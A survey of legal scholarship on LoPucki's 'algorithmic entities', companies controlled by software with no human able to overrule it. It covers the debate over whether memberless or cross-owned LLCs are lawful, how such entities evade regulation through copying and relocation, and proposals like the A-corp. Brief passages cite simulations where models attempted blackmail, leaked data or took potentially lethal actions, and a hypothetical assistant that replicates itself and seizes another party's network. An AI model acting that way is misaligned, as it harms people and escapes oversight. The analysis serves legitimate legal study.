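# Reception and criticism of Lynn LoPucki's "Algorithmic Entities"

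## What LoPucki argued in 2018

An algorithmic entity is a company or other legal entity in which a computer program makes all the decisions and no human can overrule or modify the program. The term comes from Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that anyone can lawfully set up such an entity in most of the world, that it would be more dangerous than the same software under human control, and that governments could not stop it.

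### Why a program needs a company

A legal entity is anyone or anything that the law treats as an actor. Human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts, estates and government agencies are legal entities, but ships, animals and trees are not. An entity can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Lawyers call this set of capacities legal personhood, and it implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth.

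Legally, a program is property, like a truck. A standard summary of American agency law, which Shawn Bayern of Florida State University quotes in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), describes programs as instruments of whoever uses them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody foresaw. So even a program that holds the password to a fortune in bitcoin cannot own a house. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern guessed that if a hundred lawyers were asked whether software could buy a house or file a lawsuit, all of them would probably say no.

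Bayern thought they would be wrong in practice because of the limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that an LLC could lose its last member and continue under that contract alone, with a program in charge. The later article, first appearing in 2015, added a version for states that require at least one member, in which two LLCs are each other's only member and the same program runs both.

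Bayern welcomed the prospect of algorithms controlling companies. He suggested that a network of vending machines with no owner to pay might sell goods more cheaply, and he saw "few systematic downsides" in letting people experiment. LoPucki doubted Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs but accepted that the arrangement works with two LLCs that own each other. He argued that humans should not allow such experiments and that the open question was whether humans could prevent them.

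### A strict definition

LoPucki counted a program as controlling an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program but must no longer be able to change it. The initiator, the person or entity that sets up the algorithmic entity, chooses the program's objectives before launch and afterwards neither owns nor controls the algorithmic entity.

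LoPucki's definition excludes a trading firm whose software places every order if its engineers can still patch the software. It also excludes a nonprofit corporation with no members whose directors choose their own successors, because humans decide what it does even though nobody owns it. An algorithmic entity can still have employees, lawyers, and even a human director, as long as they carry out the program's instructions and have neither the right nor the ability to control it.

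### Why anyone would start one

LoPucki offered five motives for building a business and then giving it up permanently. The first is terrorism, since an initiator could set a program to raise money for attacks or to carry them out. Some initiators would want benefits for themselves or their friends, either in cash or in favors such as harassing an opponent, manipulating share prices or posting reviews. Others would want to have a lasting effect on the world, whether out of philanthropy or malice. A donor who has seen charities depart from their donors' wishes might trust a program more. Someone else might leave a fortune to a cause so unpopular that inheritance law would not allow the gift.

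Some would be motivated by curiosity alone, like the people who wrote computer viruses at their own expense. The last motive is to escape liability. If the initiator tells the program only to maximize returns, and the program later directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the initiator intended it and might be left with a lesser charge of recklessness.

LoPucki did not see cost as much of an obstacle. A computer worth a few hundred dollars could run a program capable of operating Bayern's vending machines. IBM had spent an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion developing Watson, the system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but an initiator would need only a modified copy and a machine to run it on. He estimated that the machine would cost $500,000 to $1 million and expected the price to fall. He concluded that someone will launch an algorithmic entity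 once the hardware and software exist.

### What the company adds, and what the missing human adds

A program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin can commit the crime and collect the money without a company. Spending the money is harder, because without a legal identity the program cannot lease a building, open a bank account, sue to enforce a contract or have goods delivered from Amazon.

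A fake human identity would help an algorithm only for a while. Creating one is a crime, someone may discover it at any time, and a businessman who never appears in person loses credibility. But anyone can legally form as many companies as they like, and nobody is surprised when a company sends different people to different meetings. The entity therefore gives the algorithm an identity that works in lawful commerce. LoPucki still expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because that is where having no human to catch or punish helps most. He found it easy to imagine one that matches hired killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC and launders its fees through shell companies.

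A program with a human accomplice could also do much of this, and Bayern had argued that removing the accomplice makes little difference. LoPucki thought it mattered a lot, and gave three reasons.

LoPucki argued that algorithmic entities would be more ruthless than entities run by people, and that threats would not deter them. Virtually any human controller would stop somewhere, but a program has sympathy only if someone builds it in. The prospect of prison, the disapproval of friends and relatives, and the risk of dying in their own attacks all restrain people who run companies. An algorithmic entity risks only the resources it spends, so a government might make one method too expensive but could not frighten the entity into giving up its goal.

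The remaining reason is that algorithmic entities can be easy to copy. Duplicating a business that operates entirely online may only require forming a new company and copying a file, and LoPucki noted that a new company can cost as little as seventy dollars. A human who wants to multiply a company must either recruit more people, which is slow and risky, or run all the copies personally, which gives a court grounds to treat them as a single entity. Copies of an algorithmic entity avoid both problems. If a court seizes the assets of one, the others can keep operating. They can also cooperate without an agreement, since each can predict what the others will do by examining its own code.

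Copying is also a hedge against bans. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are considering a ban, and each ban has a 90 percent chance of passing. If an entity has a copy in each jurisdiction, the expected number of surviving copies is one (10 × 0.1 = 1). If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

### Three obstacles to control

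LoPucki called the first obstacle dispersion, meaning that a program could occupy almost any kind of entity, so closing off the LLC would leave thousands of others. He argued that the main US statutes on corporations and partnerships also leave room for a program in sole control, and he tested the point by registering a Delaware corporation with no board of directors. He then examined eight places abroad. Five were large economies (China, India, Japan, Britain and Germany), and the other three sell companies mainly to foreigners (the Cayman Islands, Switzerland and Ras Al Khaimah, an emirate with a free trade zone). Overall, they were less hospitable than the United States. None allows an entity with no members or shareholders, and several require a human representative. But all of them let one company own another, and LoPucki thought that a hired representative who follows instructions would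 usually satisfy the other requirements.

The second is mobility. A program can move across a border as easily as any file, and a company can change its legal home without moving its offices or assets. It can sell everything to a new company elsewhere and dissolve, merge with a foreign company, or, in many places, convert into one. Six of the eight jurisdictions offered at least one route in and one route out, while China and Japan offered none.

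A change of legal home matters because of the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that an entity's governance follows the law of the place where it was formed, wherever it operates. The usual justification is that a company should not face conflicting demands from different governments about how its shareholders and directors deal with one another. LoPucki objected that the law of the home jurisdiction also determines who may form an entity, what they must disclose, how much of that the public may see, and whether any human must take part in running the entity.

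California, for instance, applies some of its own corporate law to companies from elsewhere that operate mainly in California. These rules concern matters such as shareholder meetings and director elections, which are unimportant in a company that a program controls. Delaware would still decide what a Delaware company has to reveal about its owners. The position in Europe was similar. In the 1999 *Centros* case, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not turn away a British company that did all its business in Denmark.

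LoPucki acknowledged that governments can seize assets within their borders or set conditions for doing business there, but he observed that they mostly defer to the law of a company's home jurisdiction. He concluded that rules against algorithmic entities could not work until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them.

The third obstacle is detection. LoPucki thought the best available method was to make every company name its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, as governments had already proposed doing to combat money laundering. An algorithmic entity would then have to disclose what it is or name a false owner, and investigators report that front men usually confess when the police confront them. But LoPucki believed that no American state required this information in 2018, and researchers posing as customers had found many firms willing to set up anonymous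 companies. Where companies do not disclose their owners, an algorithmic entity would not attract suspicion by naming none.

### Charter competition

LoPucki disagreed with Bayern's assumption that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked the results. He thought charter competition, the rivalry among governments to attract company registrations and the fees they bring, made such amendments impossible. By his figures, registrations supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s.

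American scholars had been arguing about this rivalry for decades. Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, recounts how William Cary, a Columbia professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware in 1974 of favoring managers over shareholders to win their business. Cary predicted a "race to the bottom" among the states. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition leads to better law, because investors pay less for shares in a company under bad law, which gives managers reason to choose good law. Both men assumed that states compete for charters, but Loewenstein found the evidence for this unpersuasive. He thought that states other than Delaware gain much more from attracting a company's operations than from issuing its charter.

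LoPucki took a different position from all of these in a companion article. *Corporate Charter Competition* argued that states do compete for charters, that states other than Delaware and the companies' home states had captured 19 percent of the market for public companies, and that the system can produce only deregulation. LoPucki reasoned that regulation restricts, so when companies can choose their regulator, the government with the fewest restrictions wins. A legislature that banned algorithmic entities would give up fees and look unfriendly to business. It would also achieve little, because initiators would form the entities under another government's law and, thanks to the internal affairs doctrine, use them wherever they liked. Bayern had also observed in 2014 that one permissive state is enough, but treated this as good news.

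### The four changes he thought necessary

LoPucki listed four changes in the law that it would take to prevent algorithmic entities, or to control them if they already existed:

1. Governments would regulate artificial general intelligence directly, by requiring certain features in the programs and verifying that developers had installed them.
2. They would prohibit programs from controlling entities.
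3. They would require every entity to reveal its beneficial owners.
4. They would automate international cooperation so that investigators could trace money across borders in real time, which would mean amending treaties.

LoPucki did not expect these changes to come in time. Ending corporate anonymity would expose bribery and money laundering as well as algorithmic entities, so opposition would be strong, and a modest disclosure bill had already been before Congress for most of a decade. Algorithmic entities might join the opposition. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, and donors had since learned to hide behind layers of companies. LoPucki thought that if reform did not come before such entities grew rich, it probably never would.

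### Three claims, not one

LoPucki made three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

LoPucki claimed that the law permits algorithmic entities. Whether it does depends on the wording of statutes, which can differ from place to place. This was the claim on which he was most confident that others agreed with him. In *Algorithmic entities*, an opinion piece for the legal newspaper *Daily Journal*, LoPucki (2018) asserted a consensus among legal scholars that anyone with the means can put a program in control of a company without violating any law.

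LoPucki also claimed that algorithmic entities are more dangerous than the same program inside a company that humans control. Examples of harmful software therefore don't settle whether he is right. Bayern agreed with him about the entities' legality but not that they are especially dangerous.

LoPucki also claimed that governments cannot regulate algorithmic entities. This is a prediction about politics and fees, and it could fail even if his other two claims are right. He acknowledged that governments might succeed in regulating the programs themselves, but assumed for the article that they would not, and said that judging this would take a technical analysis outside its scope. He expected legislatures not to act, and expected little to change if one did. A single state outlawing algorithmic entities would count against the first expectation. Whether it also counted against the second would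 depend on where initiators went next.

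## Do company statutes allow a program full control?

Whether the law permits algorithmic entities depends first on American LLC law, which Bayern argued allows them. Most of the legal debate has been about the LLC with no members that he described, although LoPucki relied on an arrangement in which two LLCs own each other.

### An LLC with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

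1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property rights that would restrict its use.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving a zero-member LLC.

Bayern thought the program could be as simple as an online broker of cloud computing, though it would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

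The first and third steps are ordinary business practice. Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz had challenged the second, arguing that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too vague to enforce. Bayern answered that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a drafter could make this one as precise as necessary. The serious disagreement is about the fourth step. Many LLC statutes treat the loss of the last member as a reason to wind the company up. Bayern's argument depends on reading these statutes to let a private agreement override that rule, a reading LoPucki called "questionable".

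### Two LLCs that own each other

A cross-owned pair of LLCs avoids the problem. A founder forms two LLCs, gives them identical operating agreements that defer to the same program, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both.

| After this step | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|
| The founder forms both companies | Founder | Founder |
| A admits B, and B admits A | Founder and B | Founder and A |
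| The founder withdraws from both | B | A |

Neither company is ever without a member, so the rules on memberless LLCs never apply. LLC statutes allow a company to be a member of an LLC, so B satisfies the requirement that A have a member as well as a human would. If B has to act as A's member, the program decides what B does. On this basis LoPucki thought algorithmic entities were "probably" possible under the LLC statutes of all, or nearly all, American jurisdictions.

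Corporate law has long restricted circular ownership because directors can use it to keep themselves in office. In Delaware, a corporation's majority-owned subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent. Bayern found no such ban in the typical LLC statute. He added that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, since the operating agreements leave the decisions to the program.

### Scherer's case against the memberless LLC

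Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. In *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016), Scherer suggested that separate legal status for AI systems might eventually make sense. He reasoned that companies that are strictly liable for whatever a learning system does will limit how much it can learn. But he disagreed with Bayern about whether existing statutes already allow something close to such status.

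Scherer set out his objections in three blog posts in 2017 and then in a law journal article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He was responding to Bayern, not LoPucki. LoPucki cited two of the posts when he called the zero-member reading questionable. Bayern's 2019 essay replies to Scherer point by point and quotes him often, but it is an opponent's account of the objections.

According to Bayern, Scherer relied mainly on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer concluded that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replied that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a separate section lets an LLC continue for a time after losing its last member. If the definition does not rule out six months without members, a court cannot use it to decide how many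 months are too many. He also noted that the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

Scherer next argued that the statutes are written for companies with members or managers. The uniform LLC act recognizes only "member-managed" and "manager-managed" companies, so a company with neither members nor managers would seem to fall outside it. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even if it has no members or managers. Scherer also argued that New York's use of "him or her" for a manager suggested that the legislature had humans in mind. Bayern rejected this because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

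Bayern argued more broadly that memberless LLCs already exist. Virginia's statute provides for an LLC that has no members when it comes into existence, and the uniform act has a similar provision. Lawyers use such provisions to keep companies "on the shelf" until a client wants one. The provisions show that the drafters had considered LLCs without members, though not necessarily ones that trade for years, and Bayern acknowledged the difference.

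Bayern's textual case is strongest on how long an LLC may go without members. Under the uniform act, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Scherer thought an operating agreement could not change this, because the act does not expressly allow it. Bayern pointed out that the act instead lists the rules an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not on the list. An official comment to the 2013 revision describes the dissolution provisions as default rules, except those on dissolution by a court or the state.

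New York limits the time an LLC can go without members to 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern also quoted this wording in a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019). In an earlier article, he suggested that the agreement could set the period at a million years. A court might not accept that, since a million years is an odd length for a gap between members. Virginia sets no default limit.

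Bayern argued that even if the founder's withdrawal dissolved the company, the company would not disappear. Scherer had quoted a 1934 New York decision that called dissolution a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company can sue and be sued while it winds up its affairs, which may take years, and a program could run it during that time. A company being wound up would be a poor substitute for a going business, and Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) had asked in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* how far it could enter into new contracts.

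### Would a court call it absurd?

Bayern suspected that Scherer's underlying objection was simply that the scheme is too crazy for a court to tolerate. Courts sometimes refuse to read a statute literally when the result would be absurd. Bayern accepted this in principle and said he would gladly give up a literal reading even if its results were merely bad. But he doubted that a judge would find any bad results here.

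Bayern gave the example of a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover what owns it and sue. If the court declares the LLC dissolved, it is unclear whether the seller would get the house back and also keep the money, or whether the state would take the house and auction it. It is also unclear what wrong would entitle the neighbors to sue. Bayern argued that nobody is likely to challenge the founder's withdrawal on the day it happens, and that by the time somebody does, the company will have dealt with many innocent people. An online storage broker, for example, might have completed millions of transactions by then.

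His argument also had a historical precedent. Lawyers once regarded the single-owner company as a loophole, and many people believed that the Companies Act of the day was never meant to allow it. The English courts nevertheless accepted one in *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897).

The house is a harmless example, however. If LoPucki's broker of contract killings came before a judge, the state would be asking for dissolution, and the harm would be obvious. Bayern answered that courts should deal with the abuse and leave the legal form alone, as they do when humans misuse LLCs. He accepted that the state could dissolve a company run by software, as it can any other.

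LoPucki avoided the argument over memberless LLCs by relying on two companies that own each other. The absurdity objection also threatens this arrangement, although the arguments about definitions do not. A judge might decide that statutes require members so that somebody outside the company has a say in how it behaves. Two shells controlled by the same program would not serve that purpose, even if each is formally a member of the other.

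### Members who cannot act

Bayern had a fallback in case courts insist on human members, which was to keep the members and make them powerless. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members, strangers to one another, who each accept a small payment to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or any change to the agreement itself. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 can now vote in favor, so no proposal can pass. (Eleven would have been enough.)

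Bayern thought such an elaborate arrangement would rarely be necessary. Four people who like the project could remain as members and require unanimity before anyone interferes with the program. Members can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but courts seldom agree. A New York appeals court has said that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. A company that runs smoothly on software could presumably still achieve its purpose, so deadlock would not justify dissolving it.

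Not all of these arrangements would count as algorithmic entities in LoPucki's sense, which requires that no human be able to overrule the program. The four friends can overrule it whenever they all agree. The arrangement with a thousand strangers comes much closer to meeting the requirement, and Bayern described the technique as approaching full autonomy without quite reaching it. He also observed that a promoter could invent a member, since operating agreements are private and the state does not collect them. That may well be true, but it does not support LoPucki's claim that initiators can lawfully give a program full control.

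### Corporations without boards

Bayern considered the method impossible for corporations because the statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki disagreed, pointing to Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts a board in charge of every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's certificate. He and several corporate law scholars he cited read this as a default rule. To check, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter.

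LoPucki then designed a corporate version of the pair. Two corporations, Parent and Subsidiary, manage each other under their certificates. Subsidiary issues all its shares to Parent, and Parent issues none. A few courts have held that whoever sets up a corporation may own it even if it never issues shares, which would let the initiator take control later. To prevent this, LoPucki proposed that another company do the setup, renounce its rights and dissolve. He thought the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state statutes, would also allow a program full control, since it lets shareholders abolish the board by agreement. A sole shareholder can make that agreement alone, and the shareholder can be a company.

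*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* interprets the law differently, saying that corporate managers must be natural persons but that legal persons may manage other kinds of firm. The article supports this distinction and would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, because corporations have larger effects on others. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* also notes that Delaware requires directors to be natural persons.

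LoPucki himself wrote that artificial entities cannot sit on the boards of American corporations. He claimed that a Delaware corporation need not have a board, and a rule about who may be a director does not refute that. The disagreement is about how much a certificate of incorporation may "otherwise provide". LoPucki is wrong about Delaware if the certificate can only move some of the board's powers elsewhere. If it can abolish the board, the requirement that directors be human would not apply.

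BA 230 Corporation is only modest evidence for the second reading. It shows that the registry will accept a certificate that eliminates the board, but nobody contested the clause, and a court can strike down a clause that a registry has accepted. The experiment also did not put a program in control. LoPucki reported that an LLC managed the corporation, but not that software managed the LLC. Only a court ruling could establish that a corporation without directors is bound by its acts and that the company managing it needs no human in charge.

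Lawyers might have to decide before any judge does whether company statutes allow a program full control. In a merger or a sale of assets, the other side usually wants a letter from the company's counsel confirming the company has properly authorized the deal. LoPucki listed the documents he thought would satisfy counsel, but he could not learn from registering a company whether a cautious lawyer would sign.

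### Agency law

A company does business through agents, so it matters whether an algorithmic entity can have them. Dalton Powell, then a law student at Duke University, examined this question, drawing on Bayern and LoPucki. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of agency law, treats programs as instruments of their users. It requires both the agent and the principal (the party the agent acts for) to be persons, so a program does not qualify. One of its illustrations similarly excludes a dog that fetches beer from a liquor store on its owner's account.

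Powell wrote that the status of an algorithmic entity in agency law "has not been determined", and that someone who ignored the legal form might see only a program posing as a person. Powell nevertheless expected the entity to count as a person, because the LLC is one. Under the Restatement, a company's capacity depends on the law under which it exists, which for an LLC is the state's LLC statute. Agency law therefore adds neither an obstacle nor independent support, and Powell's conclusion depends on Bayern's reading of the statutes, which Powell largely adopts.

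### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

For each foreign country, LoPucki looked at the most commonly registered types of entity and reported on the one he found most open to control by a program. Bayern and colleagues, who published their article the year before his, had found some openings that he did not discuss.

A German limited liability company (GmbH) can lose its only member, for example by inheriting its own shares. German scholars have argued since 1915 about what then happens to the company. The prevailing view is that it can exist without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection to letting it continue is that nobody would make its decisions, but Bayern and colleagues point out that a program could. The GmbH would still need a human director.

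Bayern and colleagues also state that a GmbH's sole member must be a human being, which would rule out the cross-owned pair. LoPucki says that the member can be a company and that nothing prohibits circular ownership. The provision Bayern and colleagues cite refers only to "one person or several persons", and German companies routinely own GmbHs outright, so LoPucki is probably right that a company can be the sole member.

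Full control by a program is harder to achieve in Switzerland, where companies must have human directors or managers with duties they cannot delegate. A director who leaves everything to a program may be liable for its decisions. Swiss law also prohibits the circular ownership on which the pair depends. A Swiss foundation has the advantage of never having members, but it needs a board of at least three humans and remains under permanent government supervision. A foundation that existed only to run a program for the program's own sake might also be unlawful because it would have no beneficiary.

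In Britain an ordinary company must have at least one human director. LoPucki suggested appointing two companies as additional directors to outvote the human. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015 that would prevent this, but it was still not in force two years later. Bayern and colleagues preferred the limited liability partnership, which needs no board and whose two members can both be companies. The members could agree to treat the program's acts as the partnership's own.

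Both members could also resign at the same time, since no rule automatically closes a partnership without members. But a creditor could then ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off because it had no members to sign its accounts. Bayern and colleagues thought the version that keeps two members was more likely to last.

### No ruling so far

No court appears to have ruled on a zero-member LLC run by software, a cross-owned pair, or a corporation that has replaced its board with another company. In 2017 Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British techniques either. The lack of rulings doesn't favor either side, because courts won't take up the question until somebody has a reason to bring it. A win for Bayern's position in one state may matter more than a loss, because other states would normally accept the result under the internal affairs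 doctrine, while a loss would leave founders free to try elsewhere.

The first test may come under newer laws. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reported that several states had changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through code. According to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025), its clinic has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC or hold a membership interest. The school still described this as a hypothesis to test. It goes further than Bayern's proposal because an AI could be a member in its own right only if the law treated the program itself as a person, and Bayern designed his method to make that unnecessary.

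## Is the danger overstated?

The legality of algorithmic entities matters less if they add little to the dangers of software that companies already own. Bayern first raised this objection, arguing that software with "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person" can already do nearly everything an algorithmic entity could. LoPucki answered the objection in *Algorithmic Entities*.

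### A human who agrees to everything

One objection, as LoPucki summarized it, is that allowing algorithmic entities adds nothing to the risk. Companies already own most AI programs, as IBM owns Watson, and the people in charge can let a program decide as much as they like. If they let it decide everything, the company is no different from an algorithmic entity. LoPucki replied that a company with no human collaborator would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. One way to test his reply is to imagine an owner who approves whatever the program proposes, usually without reading it.

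That owner does nothing to make the program less ruthless until something goes badly wrong. Someone who has approved a thousand purchases without scrutiny might still object to a killing, and can still switch the program off. But the owner's conscience matters only if the owner finds out in time. The program's design also matters. LoPucki allowed that somebody might build sympathy into the program, and developers now train AI models to follow ethical guidelines, with mixed results. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe simulations with conflicting goals in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information. In one extreme simulation, the models took actions that would foreseeably have killed someone if the situation had been real.

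A compliant owner can make copies just as easily, by forming a hundred companies and installing the same program in each. But the authorities then have one person to pursue, who cannot escape a country's courts without leaving the country. A court might also treat all hundred companies as one because the same person controls them. LoPucki thought algorithmic entities would avoid this, but they may not, because a judge who ignores the boundaries between companies run by one person could do the same for companies run by one program. The judge would still have to find the companies, and could not easily reach the ones abroad.

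The absence of a human matters most for deterrence. An owner who signs without reading can still go to prison, so they have a reason to start reading. An algorithmic entity has no such person, but it may need people to carry out its plans. To have someone killed, it has to hire a killer, who fears prison like any other and may go to the police. The loss of deterrence is therefore most serious for crimes that a program can commit entirely online or divide into jobs that each look innocent.

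Bayern was right that a willing human gives a program almost all the same abilities, but the law can also threaten that human, as LoPucki argued. The added safety depends on how often a nominal owner would really step in, which neither of them has shown.

### What courts and regulators could still do

In a 2019 essay, Bayern described LoPucki's reaction as "honest horror" and left the benefits and dangers of such entities as "a topic for another time". He had earlier argued for allowing them on practical grounds, reasoning that special legislation would take too long to write and that refusing all recognition would rule out useful experiments.

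Bayern's one reassurance in the 2019 essay is that regulators can still forbid an LLC run by software to do certain things, and that the state and other eligible parties can sue to dissolve it. An injured person is also better off dealing with a company than with a program running on its own on a server, because the company is a named defendant and may have some money.

This does not answer LoPucki's concerns, which were that dissolving one company would leave its copies running and that an entity could move before a hostile law took effect. It answers the view that legal personhood would put software beyond the law, which he did not hold. The authorities would also have to know that a program was in charge. According to Reyes, Bayern argued that the change was not radical because customers, suppliers and regulators would rarely notice it. That is less reassuring if regulators are expected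 to step in when something goes wrong.

Bayern confined his argument to private law and treated constitutional rights as a separate question, while LoPucki counted political spending among the rights that a program would gain along with its company.

### Ordinary corporations are not very human either

Another objection is that corporations already behave in the way LoPucki fears. They pursue profit, outlive their founders, form subsidiaries cheaply and cannot go to prison. Lawyers have long complained that corporations have no conscience and cannot be physically punished.

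Reyes retells a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. Rupert Personless and his partners start a corporation that makes widgets. It grows, sells shares to the public and comes under the control of professional managers. Eventually it buys back all its shares, fires all its employees and lets computers run everything. Dan-Cohen argued that the last step changes little about the corporation's legal position. It can still enforce its contracts, and it keeps giving money to charities and to politicians who favor its business.

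Dan-Cohen wanted to show how little a corporation resembles a person. If he was right, LoPucki may have blamed algorithms for a problem with corporations. LoPucki would accept part of this, since he complained that terrorists, money launderers and corrupt officials already hide behind companies.

But Dan-Cohen's story is about legal status, and it doesn't show that Personless Corporation would behave the same way after the last employee left. Much of the restraint on a corporation comes from the law's power to punish the individuals inside it. Managers who order a crime can go to prison, and their subordinates can refuse to help or can tell a journalist. Arbel and colleagues describe a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that a legal system that could punish Walmart but not the employee would be perverse, because the employee can most easily prevent the murders.

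Given this objection, LoPucki seems to have chosen a comparison that favors his argument. He compared a program without sympathy to a human controller who would refuse to go past some point. In a large corporation, responsibility is divided among so many people that perhaps nobody feels obliged to stop anything, so removing the humans might change less there than in a one-person firm.

### Software that still needs people

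Reyes is "skeptical about the potential near-term proliferation" of the programs that LoPucki's entities would require. Software needs regular updates and patches, and that may require people. She sorts automated businesses into six categories, beginning with companies that automate only their operations, as Amazon does with warehouse robots. The most automated businesses she found are run entirely by code, but people still maintain and update it. LoPucki's algorithmic entities are a further category because no human intervenes after launch.

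This objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now. An entity that hires a programmer to fix its code takes a risk, since anyone who can patch the program may be able to take it over. A program that can maintain itself avoids this risk, and Arbel and colleagues cite AI systems that complete software tasks that would take an expert nearly five hours.

Reyes also thinks LoPucki and Bayern disagree so sharply because they have different kinds of entity in mind. This has some merit, since Bayern's examples include vending machines and LoPucki's include a broker of contract killings. But it can't be the whole explanation, because LoPucki's reply to the willing-collaborator argument is about the same arrangement Bayern proposed.

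Reyes's summary makes LoPucki sound slightly more extreme than he was. She writes that he considered the potential existence of algorithmic entities a "risk of existential catastrophe". LoPucki wrote that the system for creating companies "may vastly multiply" the risk of catastrophe that AI already poses. His evidence for the underlying risk included warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and a survey of 170 AI experts, 31 percent of whom expected human-level AI to turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This evidence concerned AI in general, and the claim that companies multiply the risk depends on LoPucki's own reasoning about identity, ruthlessness, deterrence and copying.

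Pasquale (2019) argued in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that a specific person must answer for every automated legal judgment and be able to explain it, because otherwise nobody is accountable. He was writing about software that replaces lawyers, not software that runs companies, but his principle would count against algorithmic entities too.

His main example of what happens without such a person is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on code. In 2016 a hacker found that the code would pay the same refund repeatedly before checking what it had already sent, and took more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The code made the hacker wait 27 days to withdraw the money. That gave Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, the blockchain The DAO ran on, time to arrange a change that moved the funds to an account from which investors could recover them. Some people objected that the hacker had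 done only what the code allowed. Pasquale concluded that the rescue proved the "vital necessity of human governance".

The example partly supports LoPucki's thesis and partly weakens it. An algorithmic entity with a similar flaw would have nobody inside it with the power to fix the problem, which could make an accident much worse. But the people who rescued The DAO's investors did it by changing the system it ran on, and an entity with no human controller still depends on computers, banks and networks that humans control.

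### A company as a way to hold AI responsible

Before LoPucki's warning, some writers had seen a company, or something like one, as a remedy for the "accountability gap", meaning harm by software for which no human is legally responsible. In discussing the gap, LoPucki cited a 2010 article by Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues, who reported that most writers on the subject thought limited legal personhood with strict liability would sooner or later be a good way to close it.

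Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, make a detailed proposal along these lines. They begin with an imagined case, set in 2030, in which a man asks an AI assistant to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his home because his network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection.

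The article divides the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a responsible human. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with their own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, because the human may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful user can't check every step without losing the benefit of delegating the work.

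They explain thick identity with a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. The law would have to punish Betty alone in the first case and both twins in the second, so whom to punish depends on how their goals are related.

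Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. A human forms the A-corp and discloses the ownership. A later change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The owner gives a managing AI a secret cryptographic key. The law treats whatever the AI signs with the key as an act of the A-corp.
3. The manager can give other AI systems narrower permissions. One might be able to spend up to $100, while another can only look at network settings.
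4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks the signature against a public registry. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the permissions back to the company and its owner.

An A-corp that causes harm pays out of its own assets. The owner can normally lose only what they have invested, although courts could hold the owner liable for more if, for example, the owner ordered the wrongdoing or left the company with too little money. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

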